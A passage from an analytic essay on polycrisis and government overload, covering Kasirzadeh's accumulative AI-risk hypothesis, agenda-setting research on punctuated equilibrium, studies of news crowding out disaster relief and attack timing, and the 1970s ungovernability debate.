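| No upstream failure | 0.90 | 65.6% | 0.4% |

In both of the first two cases, each challenge has a success rate of 84%, and the expected number of failures is 0.64. But the upstream failure makes challenges more likely to fail together, so three or more fail about 2.7 times as often. Someone who studied each challenge separately would miss this difference and might conclude that the societies were equally safe.

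Bunching also makes it more likely that everything goes well, so whether it is bad on balance depends on how harm adds up. Bunching doesn't change the average harm if three failures do exactly three times the harm of one, but it matters a great deal if a society can recover from one or two failures and not from three. The idea of polycrisis is based on something like the second case.

The example also shows that dealing with the upstream challenge first is a good rule only when enough other challenges depend on it and fixing it is not much harder than fixing one of the others. Eliminating the upstream failure lowers the chance of three or more failures from 3.9% to 0.4%, while making one of the four challenges certain to go well lowers it only to 1.4%. If we count all failures equally, the upstream fix prevents 0.24 failures on average and the other fix prevents 0.16. But if only two challenges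 depended on the upstream one, fixing it would prevent 0.12, and it would be better to fix one of the two directly.

The results are sensitive to the strength of the link, and a weaker link would give little reason to reorganise a government. If an upstream failure lowers a downstream challenge's chance of success to 0.8 instead of 0.6, three or more challenges fail 0.8% of the time, compared with 0.6% for independent challenges with the same average chance of success.

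### Accumulating damage

Most writing about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, describes a single decisive event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller AI-caused disruptions weaken society over time until a trigger that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

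She illustrates this with a 2040 scenario called "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. Governments, busy with their own emergencies, can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

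The scenario includes most of the links described so far. Degraded knowledge weakens the response to the blackout, and domestic crises use up the attention needed for international coordination. But the scenario is a thought experiment whose author chose each step, so it shows only that such a path is conceivable.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by pointing out that the modern world is far more interconnected. Kasirzadeh's example is COVID-19, which quickly spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that damage can spread, but it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent, and interconnection also makes it possible for regions to send each other help.

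Another objection is that the model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage because it directs attention to thresholds and early warning signs that a simpler account leaves out. But she also says that identifying those signs is an open problem and that the hypothesis needs computer simulations to validate and refine it. She therefore describes what a useful version of the model would look like but does not yet provide one.

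Much depends on how fast societies repair damage compared with how fast it builds up. Suppose AI causes five points of damage a year, and society repairs a fifth of the existing damage each year. The damage levels off at 25 points and never reaches a threshold of, say, 50. If society repairs only a twentieth each year, the damage rises toward 100 points and crosses the threshold. The accumulative hypothesis therefore requires both steady harm and repair that is slow or slows down as the damage grows. Kasirzadeh assumes that the capacity for self-correction declines, and overloaded decision-makers would be one reason for that.

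### Is polycrisis a buzzword?

The word "polycrisis" became fashionable at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2023, and a backlash soon followed. In *So you're worried about a polycrisis*, the political scientist Drezner says he has "a smidgen more sympathy" for the concept than other sceptics have, and thinks its proponents mean more than history happening. But in a passage quoted by the website Resilience, he objects that the warnings "assume the existence of powerful negative feedback effects that may not actually exist", using "negative" to mean harmful. He also calls some of the idea a dressed-up version of 1970s fears about population and resources.

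The reply in Resilience is that this label is lazy and that Drezner seems to dismiss the links between systems. That doesn't quite answer his point, because someone can accept that the links exist and still doubt that they are strong. The formula for feedbacks shows that weak loops die out.

Defenders of the polycrisis concept concede part of the criticism. Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and Janzwood write in *Earth's polycrisis is no mere illusion* that for most users the word is just a trendy alternative to "perfect storm". Lawrence admits in *Polycrisis* that it may be the latest buzzword, but argues that established concepts are not enough and that effective action needs more research. This argument is a reasonable case for a research programme, but weaker support for using the concept now to predict what AI will do.

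A further worry is that nobody could prove the idea wrong. If one crisis follows another, an analyst can draw a causal link between them, and if nothing follows, the analyst can say that the stresses are still building. The definition does exclude crises that together do the same amount and kind of harm as they would separately, but checking this means estimating what each would have done alone. A claim about a single link, such as "a jump in oil prices reduces planting in the following season", is much easier to test and could turn out to be false.

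Maps of how crises interact usually show only the feedback loops that amplify harm, so they suggest escalation whatever the facts are. The diagrams in *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis* are drawn this way, although Lawrence and colleagues say that more advanced ones add loops that dampen harm. Dampening is common. For example, an oil shock that causes a recession also reduces demand for oil, which brings the price back down.

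### What the arrows leave out

An equation can give every arrow a strength, but somebody still has to find the number. Bertolami and Elísio (2025), in *Towards a theory of coupled sociopolitical events-planetary boundaries, crises, policrisis*, borrow methods from physics to link nine kinds of social event, such as pandemics and unemployment, to nine measures of environmental damage. Their central equation is

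d²Eᵢ/dt² = −Σⱼ Rᵢⱼhⱼ

Here Eᵢ is the severity of one kind of event, hⱼ is the level of one kind of environmental damage, and Rᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between them, from −1 to 1. The left side is the rate at which the event speeds up or slows down. If the environmental damage rises and then levels off, the event's severity eventually grows with the square of time. An event that grows exponentially makes the environmental damage grow exponentially too.

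These results follow correctly from the equations, but Bertolami and Elísio choose the range of the 81 link strengths for convenience rather than measuring them. They also score the initial severity of events on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 5. The outcome depends on the signs chosen, because a crisis keeps getting worse only if the relevant strengths are negative, and the same equation pushes it towards decline if they are positive. The model also leaves out direct links between events, so it can't yet represent a war that causes a famine.

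Analysts usually substitute expert opinion for measurement, but expert opinion is unstable. Lawrence and colleagues point out that only four of the top ten risks on the World Economic Forum's 2023 list were still in the top ten a year later. They suspect that respondents named whatever was in the news. Maps of links that rest on similar surveys probably have the same weakness, and the guide allows analysts to draw on intuition as well as data.

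A map is still a good way to find paths that specialists would miss. Few people who work on pandemic preparedness would think of independent courts as part of their subject, and the map gives them a reason to. But they can't use it to work out how much of their budget should go to the courts.

A diagram of how crises cause one another may not show decision-makers what would happen if they removed a cause. Lawrence and colleagues note that when several arrows point at one crisis, each cause may be sufficient by itself, so removing one changes nothing. Alternatively, the crisis may need all of them together, so removing any one prevents it. If distrust, unemployment and a cyberattack all point to civil unrest, a government needs to know which of these is true before it decides where to send its few available people.

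## Decades of data on what governments attend to

Political scientists have measured how governments divide their attention among topics, though nobody has measured how many decisions a cabinet can make in a week. The best-known system is the Policy Agendas Project, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones created in the United States in the early 1990s. Researchers have since used its method in Britain, several other European countries, Canada, Israel and New Zealand, according to a critical review by Dowding, Hindmoor and Martin (2015), *The Comparative Policy Agendas Project*.

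The project's coders assign each congressional hearing, bill, law, presidential order or newspaper story to one of 19 major topics, such as health or defence, and one of 233 subtopics. Each item gets only one code, even if it deals with two topics. The researchers also sort the federal budget into 62 programme categories, defined the same way from 1947 onward. Coders gave the same major-topic code 95.2% of the time in the front-page stories used in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues, 2017).

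The result is a record of the share of hearings, laws or news that went to each topic each year. Most of the research looks at how much those shares change from year to year.

### Still for years, then a lurch

In their 2005 book *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner attributed the changes to a difference between the lower and upper levels of government. Departments and committees work in parallel, so a government can deal with farm subsidies, airports and hospitals on the same day. But a major change usually needs the president, the cabinet or the leaders of the legislature, who take up issues one at a time. Until an issue reaches these leaders, the people in charge of it mostly continue last year's policy with small adjustments. The leaders may then change a great deal at once.

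Jones and Baumgartner call the resulting pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. For example, if a problem gets worse by one point every month and leaders revise the policy only when it is twelve points behind, the policy stays the same for eleven months and moves twelve points in the twelfth, even though the problem worsened at a steady rate. A sudden change in policy is therefore weak evidence that something new has happened.

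The older theory, incrementalism, held that officials start from last year's policy and adjust it a little. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) worked out that if each adjustment adds up many independent signals about the world, a large set of yearly changes should follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. US budget changes from 1947 to 2003, corrected for inflation, do not follow this pattern. Far too many budget categories hardly changed, far too many changed enormously, and too few changed moderately.

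Kurtosis measures this shape. It is calculated by dividing each change's distance from the average by the standard deviation (the typical distance), raising the result to the fourth power, and averaging over all the changes. The fourth power gives rare, huge changes a lot of weight. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

A topic that moves by 10% every year, as often up as down, has a standard deviation of 10 and a kurtosis of 1. Another topic stays still in 24 years out of 25 and moves by 50% in the other, again as often up as down. Its standard deviation is also 10, but its kurtosis is 25.

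### The United States, Belgium and Denmark

Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, calculated kurtosis for 32 series from three countries. They expected kurtosis to rise from inputs such as elections and news, through parliamentary business, to budgets, because each stage requires more people to agree. They call the obstacles to action "friction". The table gives some of their figures, rounded.

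| Changes in | United States | Denmark | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election results | 8 (presidential) | 6 | 9 |
| Hearings, or formal questions to ministers | 27 (House), 34 (Senate) | 42 | 11 |
| Laws or bills | 21 | 14 | 16 |
| Budgets | 66 | 198 (money approved), 87 (money spent) | 58 |

None of the 32 series follows a bell curve, and budgets are the most extreme in all three countries. The countries share this pattern even though the American system deliberately makes action difficult, while parliamentary systems are supposed to let a majority act. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that no institutional design can remove human cognitive limits.

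The evidence for the middle step is weaker. Ordinary kurtosis can depend heavily on one or two extreme years, so Baumgartner and colleagues also report L-kurtosis, which is less sensitive to them and is about 0.12 for a bell curve. The four American input series average 0.26, as do the seven series on hearings, bills, laws and other parts of the policy process. Only the two budget series are higher, at 0.48 and 0.54. Friction may well explain the budget figures, but the American data show no sign that it builds up steadily from one stage of the policy process to the next.

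The bell-curve benchmark also assumes that most of the problems facing a government are independent. If rapid AI progress made many problems worse at once, even a government that responded in exact proportion to them would shift its attention abruptly.

A change of government explains few of the sudden shifts in the British government's priorities. The comparative study cites research by Peter John and Will Jennings on the Queen's Speech, in which the government announces its plans for the coming year. Of the 27 largest shifts, only six came in the first year of a new government.

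### Measuring the information that comes in

Most of this research uses governments' outputs to infer how they handle information. Walgrave and colleagues also measured some of the inputs. Using 31,034 front-page stories in the *New York Times* and 15,435 congressional hearings from 1996 to 2006, they tested whether a topic's share of the front page predicted its share of hearings over the following months.

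When a topic's share of the front page rose by one percentage point, its share of hearings later rose by about 0.44 points. The researchers then separated out "media storms", in which coverage of a topic jumps by at least 150% in a week, fills at least a fifth of the front page and lasts a week or more. An extra point of coverage brought 0.26 points of hearings without a storm, 0.39 after one month with a storm, and 0.53 after two. Walgrave and colleagues take this as evidence that politicians ignore weak signals and over-respond to strong ones.

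However, the same regression has a negative term of 2.4 points for the storm itself. Together, the two terms mean that a month with a storm raises a topic's predicted share of hearings only if the topic filled more than about 18% of the front page over the whole three months. Below that, Congress held fewer hearings than the same amount of ordinary coverage would predict. So the results fit an over-response to a few enormous stories, but not to storms in general.

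They also don't show that news causes hearings, since an event like a hurricane can produce both. Walgrave and colleagues treat news as one source of information about events and don't claim that it has an independent effect. Their full model explains only about 5% of the variation over time within a topic.

They also tested whether hearings depended on how far a few stories dominated the front page, and found no significant effect. This is weak evidence against crowding out, because the test could hardly have detected it. The measure of front-page dominance has the same value for every topic in a given month, and the topics' shares of hearings must add up to nearly the same total each month. If one topic gains share and fifteen lose it, the average share stays about the same.

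### When one topic surges

A better way to look for crowding out is to measure how varied the agenda is. Researchers use entropy, a measure of how evenly attention is spread. If topic i has share pᵢ of an agenda with n topics, the entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is

−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln n.

It equals 1 when every topic has the same share of the agenda and 0 when one topic takes up all of it. If one of 19 topics takes 40% and the rest share the remainder equally, the score is 0.82, and the agenda is as varied as one split evenly among about eleven topics.

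Will Jennings and nine colleagues used this approach in 2011 to compare the agendas of executives in several European countries and the United States since the Second World War. When the economy, defence, foreign affairs or the running of government took up more of the agenda, the rest of it became less varied. Some topics got attention only when these core matters needed little. This is consistent with leaders dealing with the most pressing issues first and reaching others if there is room.

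But entropy can fall without any topic losing attention. Suppose a legislature holds ten hearings on each of 19 topics, and then a crisis raises one topic to 120 hearings while the other 18 keep their ten. The crisis topic now has 40% of the hearings, every other topic's share has dropped by more than a third, and entropy has fallen from 1 to 0.82.

### The Olympics and disaster relief

The best causal evidence on crowding out comes from natural experiments, in which chance exposes similar cases to different conditions. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) begins with two storms in India. One killed 250 people at a quiet time for news. American television covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released relief money. About a year later, another storm killed 278 people on the day of a school shooting near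 Atlanta. The networks did not cover the storm, and its victims received no US government relief.

Two storms could differ by chance, so Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries from 1968 to 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19% of them. The researchers needed something that would reduce news coverage of a disaster without being related to how much help the victims needed, so they used the Olympic Games and "news pressure", the number of minutes evening broadcasts gave to their top three items. They controlled for country, year, month and type of disaster.

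A disaster during the Olympics was about five percentage points less likely to appear in the news and about six points less likely to receive relief. Only 19% of disasters received any relief, so the six-point drop is a reduction of almost a third. A disaster during the Games needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day. A disaster during the busiest periods for news needed about six times as many deaths to have the same chance as one during the quietest.

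If competing news affects relief only by reducing coverage, dividing the fall in relief by the fall in coverage gives the effect of coverage. Using both measures, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a news story raises the chance of relief by about 70 percentage points, with a standard error of 25. This estimate applies only to borderline disasters, which make the news on a quiet day but not on a busy one. Across all disasters, they think the average effect is at most about 16 points, because many would get relief, or fail to get it, whether or not the networks covered them.

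It matters for the simultaneity claim whether the Olympics crowded out the news or distracted officials. Eisensee and Strömberg argue that the Games crowded out the news. The effect stayed the same when they removed the four politically charged summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984. They also found similar effects after dropping the busiest third of each year's observations, though the estimates were less precise. It is hard to see why officials would grow more generous merely because television had little to report.

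This is persuasive but not conclusive. With the Olympics alone, the division gives an effect of 1.1, which is too large because a news story cannot raise a probability by more than 1. The excess could easily be chance, but it could also mean that the Games reduced relief in some other way, such as by distracting officials. The study's most secure finding is that officials neglected some disasters because less public pressure reached them, a problem that more staff in the relief office would not fix.

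Delegation did not remove the problem either. An ambassador could declare a disaster and release the first money, up to $25,000 for most of the period, without waiting for a president to find time. But the ambassador's decision still depended on what American television was showing.

Slow disasters were the least likely to be covered. The networks covered about 30% of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, but less than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Allowing for the country, the date and the number of people affected, a food shortage had to kill about 39,000 people for every one killed by a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. Slow disasters get less coverage because they give television less to film, so they would be at a disadvantage even in a quiet year. In the queueing model, by contrast, slow matters wait because they have no deadline.

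Eisensee and Strömberg also looked for "disaster fatigue", in which one disaster makes the media lose interest in the next, and found the reverse. The networks were about seven percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. Two crises therefore don't always compete for coverage, and a crisis may get coverage more easily when a related one is already in the news.

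### Attacks timed for a distracted audience

The disaster study relies on the fact that nobody chooses when an earthquake happens. But people do choose when to attack, announce or legislate, and they may time some of these events to coincide with a distraction. On the afternoon of 11 September 2001, Jo Moore, an adviser to the British government, sent her superiors a memo recommending that they use the day to release any news they hoped to bury.

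Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, tested this with daily records of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict from 2000 to 2011. They listed events that dominate American television, are scheduled in advance and have nothing to do with foreign policy, such as party primaries, presidential inaugurations and big sports events. Israeli forces attacked on 53.2% of the days before such events and on 38.7% of other days, as Zhuravskaya (2017) reports in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines*. The number of victims per day was about one and a half times as high before these events as on other days.

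Several other results suggest the timing was deliberate. The pattern holds for attacks with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians, but not for those with light weapons. It does not appear for targeted killings, which the army considers too urgent to postpone. News about sudden natural disasters, which nobody could have planned around, had no significant effect. Planners seem to have cared most about the following day's news because that is when television shows funerals and interviews with victims' relatives. Durante and Zhuravskaya found no sign that Palestinian groups timed their attacks to American news, though they point out that those groups may gain as well as lose from publicity.

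The evidence of motive is indirect, but in 2002 Moshe Ya'alon, the incoming chief of staff, said publicly that the army scheduled helicopter operations after dark because they were harder to photograph then. The response is also limited, since Durante and Zhuravskaya estimate that planners would give up a borderline attack only if they expected its coverage to rank in the top fifth for length.

This is another way crises can overlap, besides chance and a shared cause. Someone who wants to avoid scrutiny has a reason to act when others are busy, so a government in a long, visible emergency should expect more unwelcome moves elsewhere than usual. The study only partly supports this, because the planners were avoiding a television audience, and there is no evidence that they were exploiting overloaded officials in Washington. They also responded only to events they could predict, which suggests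 that the first day of a sudden crisis is less attractive to an opportunist than its third month.

### Is attention the same as policy?

Dowding and colleagues question what the Policy Agendas Project measures and whether its theories explain its findings. One of their objections is that the project measures attention rather than the content of policy. A hearing on expanding a health programme and a hearing on abolishing it both count once, under health. A government can reverse its policy without any change in the topic counts, or discuss a subject for years and do nothing. The older theories the project claimed to refute were about the content of policy, so a record of attention can't refute them.

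This objection applies less to the budget figures, because spending is closer to policy than talk is. But the figures don't show what the money bought, and a sudden rise in spending could pay for more of what governments were already doing.

Another objection is that high kurtosis doesn't show what caused it. Friction produces lurches, but so do cascades, in which politicians rush towards an issue because they see others doing so. Walgrave and Vliegenthart's *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, a study of the Belgian parliament and media in the 1990s, found that both contributed independently. The media results in the three-country comparison also suggest that friction is not the only cause, because news coverage lurches even though editors can change the subject with almost no institutional obstacles.

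Even gradual adjustment can produce a high kurtosis if researchers pool topics that differ in how much they normally vary. Suppose nine topics in ten have yearly changes that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, and the tenth follows one with a standard deviation of 50%. No topic has more extreme changes than its own bell curve would produce, but the pooled changes have a kurtosis of about 25, close to the figure for House hearings. Jones and Baumgartner pool the budget categories because each has too few years to analyse alone.

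Jones replied that it was unfortunate to identify the project with punctuated equilibrium, since he sees it as a system of measurement that people can use to test that theory or any other. This is a fair defence of the data, and the studies of media storms and agenda diversity show how useful a common set of codes can be. But it doesn't answer the criticism of the theory, because someone can accept all the data and still doubt that the serial attention of leaders explains the lurches.

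### Fixed and expandable agendas

If the size of the agenda is fixed, attention to a new crisis has to come from other issues. If it can expand, a government may handle the crisis by working more, which weakens the case that simultaneity is the main difficulty. The most common calculation in this research can't show which is true, because it measures attention in shares and so treats total capacity as constant. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that the size of an agenda "is not absolutely fixed" and find a similar pattern when they use counts. That makes their result on lurches more reliable, but it also means that lurches are compatible with either kind of agenda.

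They also find that large increases in attention are more common than large decreases, and suggest that governments move into new areas faster than they leave old ones, which would mean that agendas tend to grow. But part of the difference comes from measuring changes in percentages. A rise from ten hearings to twenty is an increase of 100%, while a fall from twenty back to ten is a decrease of only 50%.

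Committees have some room to expand. The 15,435 hearings in the media study come to about 117 a month, which is possible only because many committees meet in parallel. A direct test of crowding out would check whether the total number of hearings rises during a crisis. If Congress normally holds 117 hearings a month and a crisis adds 40 on one topic, a total of 157 would mean that other topics lost none overall, while a total of 117 would mean that they lost 40. This test would still miss some crowding out, because officials can move staff without cancelling a hearing. Britain, for example, took people off pandemic planning to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

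Crowding out is clearest where space is limited, as in a half-hour news broadcast. A leader's day is limited too, which fits the finding that core matters reduce the variety of executive agendas, but none of these studies measures how leaders spend their hours. Most likely, committee agendas expand fairly easily and leaders' agendas much less so. If so, a growing number of hearings or AI bills would be poor evidence that a president or prime minister has time for another major decision.

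## The 1970s prediction that democracies had become ungovernable

In the mid-1970s many politicians and scholars thought that democratic governments faced more demands than they could meet, a condition they called overload. Oil prices had jumped after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, inflation was high, strikes were frequent, and the Watergate scandal had forced an American president to resign. Willy Brandt, who stepped down as West German chancellor in 1974, reportedly gave democracy in Western Europe "only 20 or 30 more years", a remark quoted in *The Crisis of Democracy* (Crozier, Huntington and Watanuki, 1975). The economic journalist Samuel Brittan expected liberal democracy to end within a generation, according to *Overload, decline and government failure* (Smith, 2025), a review of sixty years of writing about British crises.

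These were forecasts, and half a century is long enough to check them.

### King's argument about Britain

The political scientist Anthony King made the British case in a 1975 article, "Overload". Britain's government had just lost two contests with the coal miners. In February 1972 a mass picket closed the gates of the Saltley coke works, which the socialist historian Saville (1985) thinks effectively decided the first strike. When the miners took action again in the winter of 1973–74, Edward Heath's Conservative government put industry on a three-day week, then called an election over who governed the country. The election produced the first hung parliament since 1929, and Heath lost office (Bogdanor 2015, *The General Election, February 1974*).

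King began by arguing that British governments held themselves responsible for a much wider range of matters than they had ten or twenty years earlier, and that the range was still growing fast (quoted by Moran in *Tony King’s Vision of an Overloaded Government Didn’t Materialise*). He wrote that people had once looked to God to order the world, then to the market, and now to government.

King then argued that because almost everyone in a complex economy relies on strangers for power, transport and food, a group that others rely on can gain a lot by refusing to cooperate. He compared two miners' disputes to show the change. In 1926 the miners stayed out for almost six months, and the University of Kent's *History of Mining Strikes* puts the number of strikers during that year's nine-day General Strike at about 1.5 million. Yet King thought the effects were limited. In 1974 a shorter dispute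 with far fewer strikers disrupted the whole economy and helped bring down a government. Two cases can't establish a trend, though, and complexity wasn't the only difference between them, because by 1974 oil had become scarce and expensive, which made coal harder to replace.

Finally, King argued that governments' capacity had fallen while their responsibilities grew. He stressed the combination: "It is the two coming together." The queueing model shows why the combination could matter. Suppose a leader can decide ten matters a week and receives 6.5, so the average matter takes two days from arrival to decision. That average rises to about three days if 20% more matters arrive, to just under five days if capacity instead falls by 20%, and to five weeks if both happen.

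King's "capacity" included both the time to make a decision and the power to carry it out. Even with plenty of time, the cabinet in January 1974 would still have needed coal. The overload thesis is therefore only partly about decision bandwidth, and some of its remedies would not help a leader who is short of time. According to *Tony King* (Weale, 2020), the only remedy King himself could suggest was to lower people's expectations of government.

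### Three regional diagnoses

*The Crisis of Democracy* was a report to the Trilateral Commission, which private citizens from Western Europe, Japan and North America founded in 1973. Its introduction comes closer than King did to the claim about simultaneity. It describes external shocks, changing social values and strains that democracy itself produces, and argues that governments could cope with the shocks much more easily if they did not also face the strains. Each author then wrote about one region, and they disagreed about how bad things were.

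Michel Crozier, a French sociologist, thought Western Europe was in the most trouble. He argued in his chapter that European governments had once kept their work manageable by holding most people at a distance. By the 1970s, more groups could organise, news travelled instantly, and democratic values made it hard to refuse anyone a hearing. But officials still sent decisions up to the centre, so "any kind of minor conflict becomes a governmental problem".

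Crozier's best example compares two transport decisions in Paris. In the 1890s the public debate over the city's first underground railway was slow and lively, and the decision was sound. In the 1960s officials planned a regional express line in semi-secrecy, with heavy lobbying and infighting, and the social and financial returns were much poorer. Crozier blames overload due to "confusing centralization". This supports his point about officials but fits poorly with the idea that public participation was the problem, because the better decision had more open debate. His main exception was Sweden, which had relieved ministers' staff of technical decisions and given more power to local authorities.

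Crozier also described the crowding out discussed in earlier sections. European governments had to change how they governed while dealing with inflation and the energy crisis, and the crisis forced them to put short-term matters first. He feared that communist parties might come to power in Italy, France and Spain as the only organisations able to restore order, though he called this disaster "not even likely".

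The American political scientist Samuel Huntington, who wrote the chapter on the United States, argued that a surge of democratic participation in the 1960s had made government do more while people trusted it less. He reported that total government spending rose from 27% to 33% of national output between 1965 and 1974, although defence spending fell from 7% to 6%. At the end of the 1950s, about three-quarters of Americans thought the government was run for everyone's benefit, but only 38% thought so by late 1972.

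Huntington doubted that failed policies explained much of this. Black Americans turned against the Vietnam War earlier than white Americans, yet in 1968 they were more likely to think government served everyone (63% against 49%). He concluded that the country suffered from an "excess of democracy", and that democracy usually needs "some measure of apathy and noninvolvement". He predicted that the surge would moderate.

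Joji Watanuki, a Japanese sociologist, wrote that his country's democracy was "not in a serious crisis at the present moment". He thought the traditional values of obedience, frugality and loyalty to the group were still holding back popular demands. But he thought these values might run out, and he expected the delayed effects to appear in the early 1980s. He also thought the Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed since 1955, might lose its majority, and that coalition government would slow decisions down.

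### The left-wing version

Writers on the left saw many of the same symptoms but blamed capitalism. James O'Connor and Claus Offe argued that the state had to keep spending on welfare to make capitalism acceptable, and that this spending would exceed the state's revenue. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas added that each attempt to fix the economy could weaken the state's legitimacy, meaning people's acceptance of its right to rule. Smith gives the example of British incomes policies, which limited wages to hold down inflation but reduced trade unionists' support for the governments that used them.

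These Marxist writers thought the conflict was between welfare and profit, so they would not have thought lower expectations would solve the problem. Huntington replied that they were blaming capitalist economics for something democratic politics had produced.

### Objections to the thesis

The political scientist Anthony Birch examined these theories against the British evidence in *Overload, Ungovernability and Delegitimation* (1984). In his summary, Crozier and King argued that expectations rose quickly, governments inevitably disappointed many of them, and public confidence fell seriously as a result. Evidence of rising expectations is therefore not enough to support their argument, since the other steps might not have followed. Birch also cites the philosopher Brian Barry's suggestion that the golden age some people took as normal had lasted only from 1950 to the mid-1960s. If Barry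 was right, the 1970s looked ungovernable partly because people compared them with about fifteen unusually easy years.

Extrapolation was also a problem. A footnote in *The Overloaded Crown* (1976) mentions a statistical model that predicted a government's popularity from unemployment and inflation. Using the 1975 figures, the model predicted that less than 0% of voters would support the government.

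Others objected that talk of overload or decline served a political purpose. The historian David Edgerton, whom Smith cites, argues that "declinism", the belief that Britain was failing, was a device to justify Margaret Thatcher's free-market policies. Critics can also cite Huntington's chapter, where he wrote that marginal groups, "as in the case of the blacks", were becoming full participants in politics, and warned in the next sentence about overloading the system with demands.

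The claim's political convenience doesn't make it false, but the objection exposes a problem with counting demands. A request for a subsidy and a demand for equal rights both add to a government's work, and counting them doesn't show which of them the government should refuse. Huntington himself described the gains of newly active groups as evidence of the system's ability to respond.

### How the forecasts turned out

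| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt: Western Europe loses its democracies | 1994 to 2004 | Wrong; Greece, Portugal and Spain became democracies too |
| Brittan: liberal democracy comes to an end | Within a generation | Wrong |
| King: groups will not refuse to cooperate less often | No date | Wrong for strikes, which became rarer |
| Crozier: communist parties might take over in Italy, France and Spain | No date, and "not even likely" | They did not |
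| Huntington: the democratic surge moderates | "In due course" | Too vague to score |
| Watanuki: delayed strains reach Japan | Early 1980s | No breakdown; the same party governed until 1993 |

The forecasts of collapse were wrong. Democracy's survival counts more against Brandt and Brittan than against the three Trilateral authors, none of whom said collapse was likely. King's error is more informative because he described a mechanism, and we can see what happened to it.

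### How Britain shed load

Moran identifies four changes that undid King's forecast:

- The government sold nationalised industries, mostly under Thatcher, so that ministers no longer ran them.
- About 1.5 million publicly owned homes passed into private ownership. Public rents had been a sensitive political issue, and housing became a matter for financial markets.
- Governments moved decisions to bodies that voters do not elect, including regulators for the privatised utilities and the European Commission, which took on competition policy. In 1997 a committee of the Bank of England took over interest rates.
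- Long Conservative rule after 1979 weakened the unions' power to withhold cooperation.

The first three changes reduced what ministers had to decide or answer for, while weakening the unions made decisions easier to carry out. The Conservatives had prepared to do this. Saville describes a party report on the nationalised industries, published by *The Economist* in 1978, as part of their planning for a return to power. When the miners went on strike again in 1984, the government had large stocks of coal. The strike lasted a year and the miners lost, although the economy was no simpler than it had been in 1974. King had treated dependence as a product of modern society, but a government could reduce it by preparing.

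In *Whatever Happened to Overloaded Government?* (2018), Moran calls the new arrangements "Madisonian", after the American founder James Madison, because they insulated policymakers from democratic pressure. Lodge, in *Crisis, Resources and the State*, describes a similar dispersal of power to agencies, contractors and international bodies across the Western world. This dispersal relieved public finances partly by making individual users pay for services, but it also made it hard for citizens to know whom to blame. Some of the load that governments shed may therefore have been blame for problems that remained.

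These changes may explain only part of the calm that followed. Britain's economy grew without interruption from 1992 to 2008, and Smith attributes this to cheap credit, low energy prices and China's expansion as well as a freer labour market. A government with growing revenue can satisfy more demands, so Britain's might have looked less overloaded even without the reforms.

Comparison with other countries raises a further doubt. Moran calls Britain's privatisation programme the most ambitious of any large capitalist economy, but the other large democracies sold less and also survived. They may have reduced the demands on government in other ways or faced fewer of them, or overload may never have been as dangerous as people thought.

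King's claim was also conditional. He argued that governing becomes harder when responsibilities grow and capacity falls, and Britain then cut the responsibilities. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence against him. But this defence could make the thesis impossible to refute, because a supporter could say that any democracy that survived must have reduced its load somehow. A fair test would need a measure of load that doesn't depend on whether the government broke down, and nobody in this debate had one.

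### The load that came back

Ministers who sell a service still have to write its contracts, regulate its prices and deal with its failures. Moran argues that the methods Britain used to reduce expectations created new ones, and that the resulting difficulties led to the failures described in *The Blunders of Our Governments*, King and Ivor Crewe's 2013 book. Many of the worst involved privatisation and outsourcing, including Individual Learning Accounts, a training scheme the government ran with the contractor Capita.

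By then King had changed his diagnosis. Weale notes that King's work no longer conveyed a sense of intractable problems. King and Crewe defined a blunder as an avoidable mistake, such as the poll tax, which the government replaced with a property tax that had been available all along. They blamed blunders on groupthink, frequent reshuffles of ministers, suppliers who knew more than the officials buying from them, and too little deliberation. Too little deliberation could result from overload, but ministers can also fail to deliberate when they have plenty of time.

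Some of the load returned suddenly after the financial crash of 2007–8, when governments rescued banks and nationalised some of them. Lodge writes that the overload theorists had seemed mistaken before 2008, but that the world looked very different by 2012. Markets had taken over many ordinary decisions, but the state still had to step in when they failed. Handing decisions to markets can reduce a government's average workload without reducing its peaks, and in the queueing models bursts of work cause the longest delays.

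The argument about ungovernability has returned to Britain. In *Is the UK ungovernable?*, written after the elections of May 2026, White agrees that repeated shocks have made governing harder but blames weak leadership and calls the claim that the country is ungovernable a cop-out. White adds that voters who saw the state pay wages in the pandemic and hold down energy bills now expect similar help with the cost of living. Smith thinks the present trouble comes from the state's lack of capacity, not from excessive demands. If so, lowering expectations would be a poor remedy.

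### Dangers that no market can take

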